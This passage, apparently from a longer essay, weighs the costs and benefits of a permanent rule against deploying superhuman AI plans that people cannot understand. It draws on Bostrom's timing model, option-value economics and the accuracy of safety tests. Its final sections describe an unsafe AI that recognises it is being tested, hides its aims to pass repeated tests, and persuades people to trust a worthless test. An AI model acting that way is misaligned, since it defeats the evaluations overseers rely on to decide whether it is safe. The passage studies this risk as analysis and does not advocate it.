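Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want superintelligence if they care about the length and quality of their own lives. He estimates that they have about 40 years left on average. He assumes superintelligent medicine could let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and so live for about 1,400 years. Building superintelligence would then raise life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk p below 97%. On the scale used here, R would be about 3.

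That figure compares having superintelligence with never having it. If doctors could extend lifespans to 700 years using only treatments they understood, the break-even risk for lifting the rule would be 50%. The figure also depends on enormous gains in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

The 97% figure also depends on valuing a 1,400-year life 35 times as much as a 40-year one. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so in later versions of his model he gives less weight to each additional year. With the mild adjustment he takes from health economics, the simple comparison still gives a limit of about 93%.

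A deeper problem is that the model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies like a certainty that 97% of people die. Jones's models do something similar, and he notes that many people instinctively disagree. If 97% of people died, the survivors could have descendants, but nobody could after extinction.

Bostrom then lets people wait. Safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed share each year, while people go on dying of other causes. The best waiting time is:

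t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk if people launch now, m₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year, m₁ is the later rate of 1/1,400 and r measures how fast safety improves. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. With a starting risk of 50%, it gives these results:

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
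| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety work progresses quickly, and if it progresses slowly, waiting is pointless for people who will die before it helps them. In this model, never launching superintelligence is the best choice only if the risk starts above 97% and safety work achieves nothing. Bostrom favours moving quickly until superintelligence is technically possible, then pausing briefly before deploying it. He says this analysis doesn't by itself settle what governments should do.

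He also observes that old, sick and poor people should usually prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long. This is a claim about their narrow interests, and their opinions may differ. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström writes that he is 58 and finds the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, partly because he would like to reach 65. Many people also care about their grandchildren, although Bostrom replies that the young care about their grandparents too.

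### Everyone who might ever live

The answer changes completely if possible future people count as much as living ones. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that humanity loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives for every second it delays settling the nearby galaxies. He still argued against haste, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for one billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that time.

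On this view, the health agency should accept a delay of centuries to make a superhuman AI slightly safer. That supports a long restriction, but a permanent restriction isn't a delay. If it reduces the value of the future by 10%, that reduction lasts for all the billions of years, so people must again compare R with 100.

In the same paper, Bostrom counted an outcome as an existential catastrophe if it destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly defined an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An outcome could count as one even if people survived and lived quite comfortably, as long as they could never regain the better futures once open to them.

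By this standard, the permanent restriction could itself be an existential catastrophe. It would probably not be one if R is 90, since the loss would hardly be drastic, but it could easily be one if R is 10. A ceiling fixed at today's understanding would hold people back more with every century. But if the permitted set grows with human understanding, people might be able to follow almost everything after a million years, and R would be close to 100 for anyone who takes such a long view. The loss would then remain large only if some very valuable plans stayed beyond human understanding forever.

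Even someone who counts all future people shouldn't want to wait indefinitely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) balances the danger of launching AI against other dangers that continue until a safe AI removes them. Humanity should wait as long as another year of safety work adds more to its chance of survival than those other dangers take away. Suppose the other dangers have a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying humanity each year, while AI risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is then about 22 years, when AI risk is just under 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

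### Whether the restricted future could be enough

A defender of the permanent restriction can reply that R is high because people's needs are limited. People with good health, long lives, interesting work and freedom from poverty might gain very little from the plans they can't understand. Jones's results with γ at 2 or 3 support this for wealth.

The same reply is less convincing for length of life. Bostrom discusses the "full cup" view, on which a life of about 70 years is full and further years add little. He thinks people find this plausible mainly because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which the new medicine might remove. Even now, many old people want to go on living. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

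The full-cup view doesn't always favour the restriction either. Suppose the drug-resistant infection kills people in their thirties and only Plan B, the molecule nobody can explain, would save them. On this view, they have the most to gain. The full-cup view therefore supports the restriction much better once understandable medicine has given nearly everyone a full life.

Another reply is that a future that people direct may be worth more than one that an AI directs, even if the AI makes them richer and healthier. Suppose the restricted future is worth 90, while a successful future run by AI is worth 85 because people no longer steer it. Lifting the rule would then be a mistake even with no risk of catastrophe.

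This reply assumes that lifting the rule would make people lose control of their affairs. That is far more plausible for many plans like Plan C, the farming and trade rules, than for an unexplained antibiotic. If self-government is worth five or ten points in the calculation, a large enough benefit can outweigh it, so someone who thinks people shouldn't give it up for any benefit isn't really using the formula.

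### Keeping the choice open

The comparison so far has assumed that people must lift the rule now or keep it forever. They could also keep it for now and decide later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied this choice for natural environments that people want to build on or farm. A country that leaves a forest standing can still clear it later, but can't get the original back after clearing it. If the country expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, this flexibility has a value of its own, which economists call option value or quasi-option value.

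Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give an example of what people might learn. Botanists found a wild relative of maize on a Mexican mountainside where developers planned to build. If the developers had built first, they would have destroyed the plant without anyone knowing what it was. Unlike ordinary maize, it grows back each year without replanting. A successful cross between the two might have saved American farmers about $4 billion a year, although Fisher and Krutilla call this figure highly conjectural.

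For AI, suppose R is 90 and the risk of catastrophe is 30%. Assume that researchers will eventually find a perfect way to tell whether the AI is safe. People have three options:

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Lift the rule now | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |
| Keep the rule forever | 90 |
| Keep the rule, then lift it only if the AI is safe | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 = 97 |

The revocable rule is worth seven points more than the permanent one. The exact numbers don't matter much, because people who keep the rule for now can still decide to keep it forever. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains that waiting is always better than committing to preservation forever if new information might show that development is worth more.

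Clearing the forest and promising never to clear it both end the choice, but only clearing it is physically irreversible. Similarly, a society can usually repeal even a "permanent" restriction on AI, but it can't undo extinction. This is a reason to prefer the restriction if people must choose one of the two extremes while they know very little, but it isn't a reason to make the restriction harder to repeal.

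Waiting also causes losses, which the 97 leaves out. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts the number of deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day. Superhuman AI might prevent only some of these deaths, and only some of its treatments would be incomprehensible, but people who died waiting for those treatments would not benefit if the rule were later lifted. Sunstein (2008) argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Since the losses from waiting are also irreversible in this sense, a defender of waiting has to show that catastrophe would be worse or much harder to make up for.

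According to the OECD, waiting also gains nothing if people can never resolve their ignorance. The forest is an easy case because biologists can study it while it stands. But if people could find out whether an AI was safe only by letting it carry out plans nobody understood, keeping the rule would prevent them from finding out. Small trials could partly avoid this problem for Plan B, but not for Plan C.

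A revocable rule might also become permanent by accident. Bostrom compares society to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps finding reasons to wait. The delay could also continue without any weakness of will. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may reasonably prefer to wait a few decades, and so may their successors. He thinks the danger is greatest under a tightly enforced international ban, because AI development couldn't continue anywhere else.

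### When a test can justify lifting the rule

No real test of a superhuman AI will be perfect. Suppose again that R is 90 and the risk of catastrophe is 30%, so people need to get the risk below 10% before lifting the rule. A safe AI passes the test 90% of the time, and an unsafe one passes with probability f. The risk that remains after a pass is:

0.3f / (0.3f + 0.7 × 0.9)

The top of the fraction is the chance that the AI is unsafe and passes, and the bottom is the chance that it passes. The risk is below 10% only if f is below about 23%. The last column of the next table shows the expected value of lifting the rule after a pass and keeping it after a failure. Keeping the rule whatever the result is worth 90.

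| How often an unsafe AI passes | Risk after a pass | Value of lifting the rule after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 96 |
| 5% | 2.3% | 95 |
| 23% | 10% | 90 |
| 50% | 19% | 83 |
| 90% | 30% | 72 |

In the last row, unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones, so the result doesn't help people tell which kind they have. The risk stays at 30%, and people who understand this will never lift the rule.

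How good the test must be depends on R. If R is 99, the test must pass an unsafe AI no more than about 2% of the time. If R is 70, people can accept a risk of up to 30%, so the AI is already at the break-even point before anyone tests it. People who disagree about whether a test is good enough may therefore be disagreeing about how much people lose under the rule.

Repeating the test can help. If unsafe systems pass half the time and each result is independent, three passes in a row reduce the risk from 30% to about 7%. But an unsafe AI that passes the first test because it recognises that it is being tested will probably pass the next two as well. Bostrom's model of safety testing assumes instead that an AI with an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 80% of its tests, so repeated passes are good evidence that the danger is low. That assumption could be badly wrong for an AI that hides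 its aims.

People would also have to estimate f, and they can't do that just by seeing the AI pass the test. They could try the test on models with a deliberately planted aim, like the one Marks's team used, but a superhuman AI might hide its aims much better than those models do. Suppose unsafe systems pass a good test 5% of the time and a worthless one 90% of the time. A pass then justifies lifting the rule only if people are at least 78% confident that their test is good.

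A defender of permanence therefore has to show that people will never have good reason to be about 78% confident in a test, though she doesn't have to prove that every test is worthless. This is a prediction about all future research, so it is much stronger than the claim that nobody can trust today's tests. The threshold depends on R and on the initial risk. If safety work reduced that risk from 30% to 9%, people could lift the rule without any test.

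Even if no test could ever be trusted, people wouldn't necessarily need to make the rule permanent, because well-informed people would examine the evidence and leave a revocable rule in place. Making the rule permanent helps only if later citizens are likely to trust a worthless test, perhaps because they are desperate for a cure or because the AI has persuaded them. In the table, that mistake reduces the expected value from 90 to 72. But if unsafe systems pass the test only 5% of the time, a permanent rule reduces the expected value by five points.

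If the case for a permanent limit rests on consequences, it has to show that people could never justifiably trust a test for lifting the limit, and that they might trust one anyway. Otherwise it needs a reason that doesn't depend on outcomes, and so can't be answered by a test result, such as the farmer's claim that nobody may govern him by rules that nobody can explain.
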